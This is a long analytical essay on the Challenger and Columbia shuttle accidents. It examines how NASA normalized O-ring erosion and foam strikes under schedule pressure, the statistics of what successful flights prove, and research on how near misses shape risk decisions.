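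Accepted damage can grow unnoticed when reviewers compare each flight only with the last one accepted. Suppose that each review accepts 10 percent more damage than the one before. No single increase looks reckless, but after seven reviews the allowed damage is 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95 times the starting figure. Reviewers would see this total growth if they compared each flight with the first standard.

The O-rings didn't follow this curve exactly. Percentage increases can't start from zero, so accepting the first burned ring was a change of kind that small steps could not have produced. That ring, from STS-2, remained the most deeply eroded one found in a field joint. Every later case in those joints was shallower and in that sense within NASA's flight experience, so reviewers watching erosion depth there saw nothing worse than the first case. But the number of damaged joints grew, as did the variety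 of damage: first blow-by, then heat on a secondary ring, then a nozzle ring that never sealed at all.

A member of the commission asked Mulloy about the case in which a primary ring had failed to seal, and whether his criteria for flight had gone up as the damage went up. He said that was correct.

### The flight schedule

NASA flew the shuttle twice in 1981, three times in 1982, four times in 1983, five times in 1984 and nine times in 1985. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA never achieved its planned flight rate. One early plan called for a launch every week. The later target of 24 flights a year was about double the 11 to 13 that the National Academies estimated four orbiters could sustain, and they put the limit lower if any orbiter needed long unplanned repairs.

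The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA needed 50,000 spare items to support 12 flights a year but had received only 32,000 by the time the stock should have been complete. In October 1985, managers of the orbiter program requested $285.3 million for spares and related support, but budget cuts reduced that by $83.3 million. Training time was also shrinking. Henry Hartsfield, an astronaut, thought that somebody would soon have had to delay a launch because the crew was not ready, for the first time in the program.

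Late changes took up experienced people's attention. More than a fifth of major mission changes came in the last five months before launch. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at the Johnson Space Center, said he spent over half his time on minor cargo that arrived late, "working on chicken eggs" instead of rocket stages.

The schedule's effect on decisions about the O-rings is harder to show, though there is some direct evidence. Two officials linked the 1983 waiver to the next launch, and the August 1985 briefing proposed using a motor test to qualify a second supplier of putty to protect the flight schedule. Perhaps more telling, nobody in authority proposed grounding the fleet, and NASA chose to keep flying during a repair program planned to last 27 months. The House committee concluded that schedule and cost had taken priority over safety. It included Congress among those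 who had created the pressure, a claim that a committee of Congress had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Ebeling heard that the temperature at the launch pad would fall to the low twenties overnight. He gathered Thiokol's engineers in Utah, who were alarmed. By 8:45 that evening they were on a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall in Alabama and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees.

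The engineers chose 53 degrees because it was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which had produced the blackened grease. They had no test showing that 53 degrees was safe. They were refusing to launch in colder conditions than they had experienced, so their limit also relied on damage they had already accepted. This weakened their case. Boisjoly said that conditions were moving "away from goodness", but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees.

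Better use of the data would have helped him. The charts compared the temperatures of flights with damage and left out the flights without any. When every flight is included, damage is clearly more common at low temperatures. Field joints were damaged on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose the dividing line afterward, so this figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Neither organization had done this analysis.

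Mulloy did not accept the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. In testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy did not deny asking whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. He said NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

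Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launch. When Kilminster read out their reasons, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody answered.

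At NASA's reviews, the burden of proof normally lay with the contractor, who had to show that the hardware was ready. Lund told the commission that on this night "the roles kind of switched", and that his side had tried to prove that the motor would not work. Boisjoly had the same impression.

The engineers could not have proved their case. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held on the day of the accident, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. The engineers could honestly claim only that the risk had gone up by an unknown amount. Under the normal rule, that would have been enough to stop a launch, but once the burden of proof shifted to the objectors, the same uncertainty counted in favor of flying.

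The history of the joint made this switch easier to miss. Because NASA had accepted O-ring damage as routine, objecting to it looked like demanding a new rule, and people usually expect whoever wants a new rule to justify it. Thiokol had also helped set the precedent by calling the results of the 53-degree flight acceptable a year earlier. The House committee noted that the company had since had many opportunities to propose a minimum temperature.

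The argument went no higher that night. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the conference call. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to that call. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts, but the House committee found no evidence that telling them would have changed the outcome. The committee's doubt seems justified, because headquarters had let flights continue after hearing about the burned rings in August. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown, but only after the accident.

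### Did the managers know what they were risking?

Many early accounts treated the accident as something close to a crime. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes "instant histories" full of misdeeds by NASA officials. The case for amoral calculation does not depend on these accounts, however, because there is other evidence that Thiokol's managers had been warned and had a commercial reason to ignore the warning. Lund had a memo in his files in which Boisjoly predicted loss of life, and the commission itself found that the managers had reversed their position, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

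Vaughan's reading relies on the years before that night. In January 1985 Mulloy ordered Thiokol to list every incident of erosion for review, and he also placed a constraint on his own boosters. Both actions would be odd if he had been gambling knowingly. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled the boosters as one of the least worrisome parts of the program. Lund said he did not realize until days later that the burden of proof had shifted. If so, he could not have factored the shift into his decision. But all of them had strong reasons to remember their own states of mind favorably.

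The engineers' testimony gives some support to each side. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that the accepted position had been "to fly without fear of failure", and he called it a mistake. He told the commission that his own "comfort basis" for continuing to fly had been the ring's behavior in the first fraction of a second, so for a while he too had accepted the damage, within limits. He thought Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch, but he did not accuse them of knowing that the joint would fail. Ebeling had never accepted that O-rings should be exposed to such heat. A commission member asked whether he had felt distress, or even betrayal, as colleagues came to accept "a little bit of erosion". Ebeling said he was sorry to hear the question, then answered yes. He had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors, but had told only his fellow team members.

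One objection to Vaughan is that she makes NASA sound more obedient than it was. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes her argument as being that the culture combined production pressure with allegiance to hierarchy and rule-following. But Marshall did not log the first erosion, on STS-2, as its procedures required, the 1983 waiver bypassed the formal control board, and nobody reported the launch constraint to the next level. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought that Reinartz might have violated a directive by keeping quiet about the conference call. Her defenders can reply that the rules were unclear, and the committee did find that NASA's levels of management had no agreed understanding of what a launch constraint was. Unclear rules could explain why nobody reported the constraint, but they don't explain why Marshall failed to log the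 STS-2 erosion.

The House committee also offered bad engineering as a simpler explanation. It considered poor communication secondary, because all levels of management had received information about the joint. In its view, top technical people at NASA and Thiokol had failed for several years to understand that information. This explanation fits the missing temperature chart and the reliance on a model that had already failed once. It fits less well with Ray, Miller and Boisjoly, who understood the danger but could not get their superiors to act.

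The later Columbia investigation supports Vaughan's account, but that support deserves some caution because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that applies her ideas. Judged only on the evidence about Challenger, her account is the most convincing one for 1981 to early 1985, when the people approving the flights seem to have believed their own analysis. It is less convincing for the last six months, after engineers had warned in writing that a crew could die. Even then, the commission's chapters on the joint and the launch decision show no manager who rated the danger as high and chose to fly anyway. Thiokol's managers had doubts but no proof, and their customer, NASA, disliked those doubts.

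## What a run of successful flights does and does not prove

The booster joints had stayed in service for years on the argument that the shuttle had flown this way before and come back, so it was safe to fly this way again. Lawrence Mulloy made a version of this argument when he pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit. Twenty-four successful flights in a row are strong evidence against a failure rate as high as one in two, but they are far too few to show that a vehicle is safe.

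### What 24 flights can rule out

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of destroying the shuttle, and no flight affects the next. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)²⁴.

| True loss rate | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

Statisticians often judge a record like 24 flights without a loss by finding the loss rate that would give it a 5 percent chance of occurring. If *p* is the chance of loss on each flight, setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the 24 flights ruled out only loss rates higher than about one in nine.

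In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights could hardly distinguish a loss rate of 1 in 100 from the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure after those flights. To support 1 in 100,000 at the 95 percent level, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 12,500 years at the 24 flights a year it hoped to reach. A single accident is much stronger evidence, because a loss on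 any given flight is 1,000 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight therefore left almost no doubt about which of the two figures was closer to the truth.

In 1982, NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after four test flights, having originally planned six. Four flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above 53 percent. NASA used the word to mean that the needs of the cargo would now come before testing, but the Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986) acknowledged that it wrongly suggested the routine of an airline.

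This also assumes the flights were alike. None of the 24 had launched with its joints below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, so they were even weaker evidence about a launch at 31 degrees.

### Where the estimates came from

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, since new rockets have faults that engineers later fix. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 50 per rocket becomes about 1 in 25 per flight. NASA's perfect record was therefore quite compatible with boosters that were no more reliable than other mature rockets.

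NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. With people aboard, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also preferred engineering judgment to numerical probabilities, and he asked why, then, their figure was so far from their engineers' figure. The preference was strong at NASA. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), "Statistics don't count for anything."

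Estimates for the main engines varied even among engineers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' faults. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on the ground, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

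He suggested two reasons for the managers' figure but did not choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first reason would be close to amoral calculation, and the second closer to Vaughan's account.

### Damage as a clue

A count of losses leaves out almost everything that happened on the flights. Feynman argued that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen almost nothing but perfect flights. If the risk was much higher, problems and near failures would probably appear before a disaster, as the burned O-rings did. He compared continuing to fly with playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. NASA was arguably worse off than a player who knows the number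 of chambers, because it did not know its odds.

The reviewers had treated the damage as evidence of safety. On the January 1985 flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered with the example of a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands, because the design allowed for no cracks. The O-rings were not designed to erode either. Erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and its depth on one flight could not show how deep it would be on the next.

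A near miss shows that something went wrong but did no harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that designers expect O-ring damage on one flight in 1,000 and think damage has an even chance of destroying the shuttle, which makes the risk 1 in 2,000 per flight. Then seven of the first 24 flights return with damaged field joints, as the shuttle's did. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, those seven safe returns lower the estimated chance that damage is fatal from 1 in 2 to 1 in 9. But damage has now occurred on 29 percent of flights, so the estimated risk per flight rises to about 3 percent, some 65 times the original figure. A reviewer who considers only the seven safe returns will miss this increase and feel reassured.

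Feynman found the same reasoning in the rules for the main engines. The original rule followed Federal Aviation Administration practice and required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the operating time that NASA wanted to certify. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in one of the pumps cracked, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. This limit no longer included the safety factor of two, and later experiments found cracks at 1,150 seconds. It then became possible to argue that only a broken blade was a failure, in which case no engine had ever failed.

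He linked this loosening directly to the schedule. Engineers often could not work fast enough to meet the original, conservative criteria and keep to a reasonable launch rate, so people altered the criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", to certify flights in time. They then used each safe return to justify the next change.

### The flights missing from the chart

Near misses are useful evidence only alongside the flights on which nothing went wrong. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The paper examined a chart that was important in the discussion on the night before the launch. The chart plotted seven flights by temperature and number of damaged O-rings. The points formed a rough U, with the most damage at the coldest and warmest ends, and people concluded that the flight history contained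 no evidence of a temperature effect.

The chart left out every flight without damage because the people who used it thought those flights added no information about temperature. But a chart of only damaged flights cannot show whether damage is less common in warm weather. A straight line through the seven damaged flights is almost flat, but across all 23 flights in the table compiled by Simonoff (1999), the odds of damage to a given ring fall by about 11 percent for each degree of warming.

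The U also depended heavily on one flight at 75 degrees, which had two damaged rings. Cherry wonders whether people would have read the chart correctly if that flight had damaged only one. Simonoff notes that the damage was also of a different kind, since gas had blown past the two rings without eroding them, while the damaged rings on all the other flights had eroded.

Dalal and his colleagues wanted to know the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees. They had data from 23 flights, since the boosters from one of the 24 were lost at sea, and each flight had six field joints. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance that a joint's primary ring is damaged at temperature *t*, the model is

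ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*·*t*

and the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage becomes less likely as the temperature rises.

A damaged ring does not destroy a shuttle by itself, so the calculation needs further steps. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* works through a similar one:

- At 31 degrees, a primary ring had an estimated 95 percent chance of eroding.
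- Gas had got past 7 of the 24 primary rings that eroded in flight, or 29 percent.
- In 2 of those 7 cases, the secondary ring had eroded as well.
- Nobody knew how often an eroded secondary ring would fail, because none had.

The committee did not set a value for the last probability. If it was 25 percent, the risk of a field joint failure on the flight was between 1 and 12 percent. The committee offered this analysis only to illustrate the method. Once the model included temperature, leak-test pressure had no clear effect on erosion in the field joints, although the commission had cited the leak test as a cause of the damage.

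Dalal and his colleagues estimated that a launch at 31 degrees had at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic failure. Waiting until the joints reached 60 degrees would have reduced it to about 2 percent. A 13 percent risk is appalling for a crew, but it still leaves up to an 87 percent chance of a safe return. If Challenger had come back, NASA would have had a twenty-fifth success and apparent proof that the shuttle could fly in freezing weather.

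The 13 percent estimate is uncertain because the launch was 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data. The National Academies' 90 percent interval for erosion at 31 degrees ran from 50 to 100 percent, and even that interval is valid only if the curve keeps its shape at temperatures below those in the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, called the extrapolation enormous and considered models of this type inherently deficient for the purpose. They proposed combining the flight data with expert judgment and calculating a separate probability for each assumption about how strongly temperature matters. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, argued that data cannot settle which model is right outside the range they cover, so an analyst has to decide how pessimistic to be.

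These are good reasons to doubt any exact figure, but they do little to support launching. The people who argued for launching relied on the same flights and extrapolated just as far, without admitting it. Thiokol's tests had also shown that cold rings spring back slowly, which was a physical reason to expect the curve to keep rising.

### Feeling safer after an escape

Better statistics would help only if people respond sensibly to near misses, and experiments suggest that they often do not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed, depending on the version of the story. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both quite differently from the one who failed. An organization that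 promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for being lucky.

In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that they felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, their choices may not reflect learning, even though surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is survivable, and asking managers to estimate the probability of failure may not reveal that they have relaxed. The finding fits poorly with the theory of amoral calculation, in which managers act on the odds as they see them. It also suggests that people can become complacent without pressure from a launch date or a major customer, although choices in an experiment carry none of the consequences of a real launch.

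Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used stories about a household in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. They counted only escapes due to chance, not those due to someone's heroic effort. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Roger Boisjoly and the managers who overruled him disagreed in much this way about the same blackened grease.

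Real airlines show a similar division. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compares each US carrier with its own record over time from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from incidents in recognized categories that had already caused accidents, so learning from a near miss usually requires an earlier accident of the same kind.

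The researchers cite Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of a missed warning. In March 2000, the plane ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before.

Airlines could not investigate every error with equal care. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, according to a press-release statement by Madsen in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Even careful counts can be hard to interpret. In one month, monitoring equipment at four airports recorded no taxiway collisions but 40 occasions when aircraft came within three seconds of colliding. Atlanta had the most, 21, but Memphis had the highest rate, about 30 per 100,000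 encounters between aircraft, compared with eight in Atlanta. A high rate could mean that an airport is more dangerous or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together.

NASA's software group had a workable way to catch errors before they caused harm. Feynman found that a separate team tested the shuttle's flight programs as a suspicious customer would, and that everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, even though it had harmed nobody. The team had found only about six such errors. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

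## How a delivery date shaped the handling of foam strikes before Columbia

Insulating foam broke off the external tank on most of the 87 shuttle missions NASA flew between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and many pieces hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. NASA had known about the foam loss since the first shuttle launch in 1981. In October 2002, while the shuttle program was struggling to meet a date for a space station launch, a large piece struck a booster. Managers put off finding the cause, and two flights later foam from the same spot on the tank fatally damaged Columbia.

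### Where February 19, 2004 came from

When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, the International Space Station was $4 billion over its projected budget. His administration limited the American part to a reduced design called "core complete". Its last piece would be Node 2, a connecting module where Europe and Japan could attach their laboratories. In November 2001 a task force on the station's costs suggested saving money by flying the shuttle only four times a year. The shuttle program office calculated that at this rate it could launch Node 2 by February 19, 2004.

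The delivery date began as a planning calculation and became a requirement because NASA's future came to depend on it. The task force's chairman, Thomas Young, proposed that the government assess NASA's performance and credibility in the fall of 2003. If NASA did badly, the station would never grow beyond core complete. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, adopted the idea and told Congress that it placed the burden of proof on NASA. A week later, Bush nominated him to run the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation", and that the agency's new managers dismissed any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet.

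The schedule had little room for delay. The shuttle Discovery was due for 18 months of maintenance, so NASA assigned Columbia to a station flight in October 2003, although Columbia was not well suited to the job because of its limited cargo capacity. Technicians could fit the docking adaptor it needed only after it returned from a science mission unrelated to the station, so a delay to that mission could also delay Node 2.

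In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the fleet because of cracks in the liners of the orbiters' fuel lines. After this and other delays, the plan required ten flights in less than 16 months. That was at least 7.5 a year, nearly twice the rate NASA had used to set the February 19 date. NASA kept the date even though the assumption behind it no longer held. In December 2002, even the task force warned that the date carried "significant risk".

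One employee told the investigators that the date seemed arbitrary to many people and that it made no sense to push toward it no matter what. The top managers who denied there was undue pressure may have been just as honest, since a manager who has never told anyone to skip a check may not see a countdown on a screen saver as pressure, even though the people who have to work weekends because of it probably do.

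They also had fewer colleagues to share the work. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell 42 percent, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. From 1994 the White House budget office required NASA to cover station cost overruns from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program. The overruns therefore reduced the shuttle program's funding, while the station's schedule set the shuttle's deadlines.

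### From a danger to a maintenance job

The shuttle's designers had banned debris from the critical zone of the tank, and they assumed that only tiny pieces would ever hit the orbiter. The specification required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped one foot. On the first flight, debris damaged so much of the shield that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen.

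NASA kept flying and repaired the tiles after each landing. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, cited foam to the Challenger commission as an example of how well his program managed risk. Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter.

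| Launch | Foam lost from the left bipod ramp | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Closed the problem after repairing the orbiter's tiles |
| January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
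| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until after the Columbia accident |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until after the Columbia accident |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for a study, eventually due after two more flights |
| January 2003 | About two feet long | Listed it as an In-Flight Anomaly after launch |

In 1983 NASA treated the damaged tiles as the whole problem and did not mention any correction to the foam in its paperwork for the next flight. In 1990 reviewers began to call foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long it took to prepare the orbiter for its next flight. This made foam one of the things that could delay a launch, which gave people under schedule pressure a reason to spend less time on it. In March 1992 NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight.

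The two labels from June 1992, "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue," contradict each other. NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that managers had decided to tolerate, while a problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. People at later reviews used the terms almost interchangeably, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this had obscured how much additional risk the program was allowed to take.

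NASA already had evidence that debris could do serious harm. In December 1988, material from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis and left 707 marks. One tile came off, and the commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, thought heat might have burned through the orbiter if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to be underneath. After a mission launched in March 1992, Atlantis returned with two gouges in the reinforced carbon-carbon on the front edge of its right wing, the same kind of panel that later failed on Columbia. NASA recorded the cause as unexplained but most likely orbital debris. Neither case involved tank foam, so they showed only that the orbiter was vulnerable. NASA handled each as a separate event.

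NASA engineers changed how they applied the foam, added more vent holes, and in 1997 began a series of nine flight tests to find a fix. The fix failed, and NASA eventually closed the problem as an accepted risk.

### The decision of October 2002

Atlantis lost a piece of ramp foam on October 7, 2002, during mission STS-112. The foam hit a ring near the base of a booster and made a hole in the insulation about four inches wide and three inches deep. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended listing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp foam loss it knew about. The listing would have held up the next launch until the problem was dealt with.

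A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, classified the foam strike as an "action", a lesser status. The external tank project had to find the cause and propose a correction by December 5, although the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

Stopping to investigate would have delayed the next flight, STS-113, which was to bring home a station crew who would pass their 180-day limit in orbit if the shuttle launched later than early December. The delay would also have made NASA miss the Node 2 date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision not to stop, as did years of growing used to foam strikes. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the managers broke with their own practice when following it would have made them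 miss the date. The date cannot explain the earlier tolerance of foam, which began some twenty years before.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31, the tank project argued in its slides that it was safe to fly because foam had not dangerously damaged any orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the bipod ramp. By the usual 95 percent standard, three safe returns after such a loss rule out only a chance of disaster above 63 percent. In two of its other reasons, the project incorrectly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. It also cited the more than 20 years' experience of the workers who shaped the foam, but experienced workers had presumably shaped the piece that fell off.

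NASA's safety office also estimated that foam had a 99 percent chance of staying on. It had counted only the flights since the previous known loss and treated the left and right ramps alike, though no one had ever seen the right one shed foam. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is 1 in 122, which would give about 99 percent. The investigators later found losses on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures of the left ramp, or about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of another loss in the next two flights was roughly one in five.

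The review classified the foam loss as an "accepted risk" and cleared STS-113 to launch. Because the foam loss had only been assigned an action, NASA's rules did not require anyone to discuss it before Columbia's flight, and the readiness documents for that mission did not mention it. Several managers later said that they had made a serious error in accepting the review's reasoning.

### Sixteen days in orbit

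Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. The next day, analysts studying the launch film saw that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so nobody could tell exactly where the foam had struck or what damage it had done.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, tried to estimate the damage. They used a program called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would dig into the tiles. Its data came mostly from small test pieces, and the foam was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests, but those tests could not establish how accurate it would be for a piece this large. The summary that mission managers received on January 24 omitted most of the uncertainty,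 and they concluded that the strike was no threat to the crew.

Pictures of the wing might have shown whether the foam had damaged it. Engineers and managers tried three times to get them from the military, which could photograph the shuttle in orbit. The head of the photo group asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager. A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance asked another NASA official. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the debris team, asked through his engineering department.

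On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who needed the pictures. She found nobody with a "mandatory" requirement and ended the effort without asking the debris team directly. Rocha's request had gone through a channel outside the mission's chain of command, so it looked like something the engineering department wanted rather than something the mission needed. The debris team then discussed how to prove that the pictures were mandatory. They would have had to show that the damage was probably serious, but they wanted the pictures in order to find out whether it was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it.

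As on the night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had moved to the engineers who were worried. Their position was weaker this time because they were only asking for information and had not said that the orbiter was unsafe. After the 1988 debris strike, Mission Control had asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect the damage on the second day of the flight. Columbia was not carrying the robotic arm that the Atlantis crew had used, which made pictures taken from outside the orbiter more valuable.

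The schedule's effect during these two weeks is harder to establish than its effect in October. The next shuttle was due to launch on March 1, and a finding that foam was dangerous would have delayed it. On January 21 Ham, a senior manager, wrote to Dittemore that the October rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is". She saw how weak the argument was, but she seems to have been thinking mainly about whether it would support the next launch, and she did not conclude that the crew already in orbit might be in danger.

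Some managers also assumed that nothing could be done if the wing was damaged. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board disagreed and described repair and rescue plans that might have saved the crew. Technicians were already preparing Atlantis for the March launch, and a rescue would have required them to speed up that work while Columbia's astronauts conserved their supplies. A rescue would have been risky and might well have failed, but NASA could not consider one while it believed the wing was sound.

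### Could foam break a wing?

There is good evidence that Ham and her colleagues sincerely believed foam could not destroy an orbiter, so they do not appear to have knowingly risked the crew's lives. An experienced tile specialist had told managers that the strike was not a serious concern. On January 23 a flight director wrote to Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". He is unlikely to have written this if people around him feared for the crew. Four days after the accident, Dittemore said publicly that it did not make sense that foam could be the root cause.

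The foam could damage the wing even though it was light enough to crumble in the hand. Once it came loose, the air slowed it abruptly, and the orbiter ran into it at several hundred miles an hour. On July 7, 2003, researchers in San Antonio, Texas, fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a wing panel at 775 feet per second, or about 530 miles an hour. The block carried about 15,600 foot-pounds of energy, 2.6 million times the impact energy in the heat shield's specification, and knocked out a piece of the panel roughly 16 inches across. A shot at another panel the month before had caused only cracks, so a strike would not always have been fatal.

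The test is strong but indirect evidence against amoral calculation. Its result surprised many people at NASA, and nobody can knowingly accept a danger they do not believe exists. The test does much less to excuse them, because it took place only after seven people had died, although NASA had owned both the foam and the panels for more than twenty years. In October 2002, keeping to the schedule also depended on believing that foam was harmless, and people in that position are less likely to pay for an experiment that might prove them wrong.

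### History as a cause

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the loss of Columbia with the loss of Challenger and counted NASA's history among the causes. Before both accidents, a part repeatedly failed to meet its design requirements, and reviewers treated each safe return as a reason to fly again. The board acknowledged that NASA had not run the shuttle program identically in the two periods, but it found that schedule pressure, a silent safety program and little concern about unexpected performance had all returned. It argued that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the first accident.

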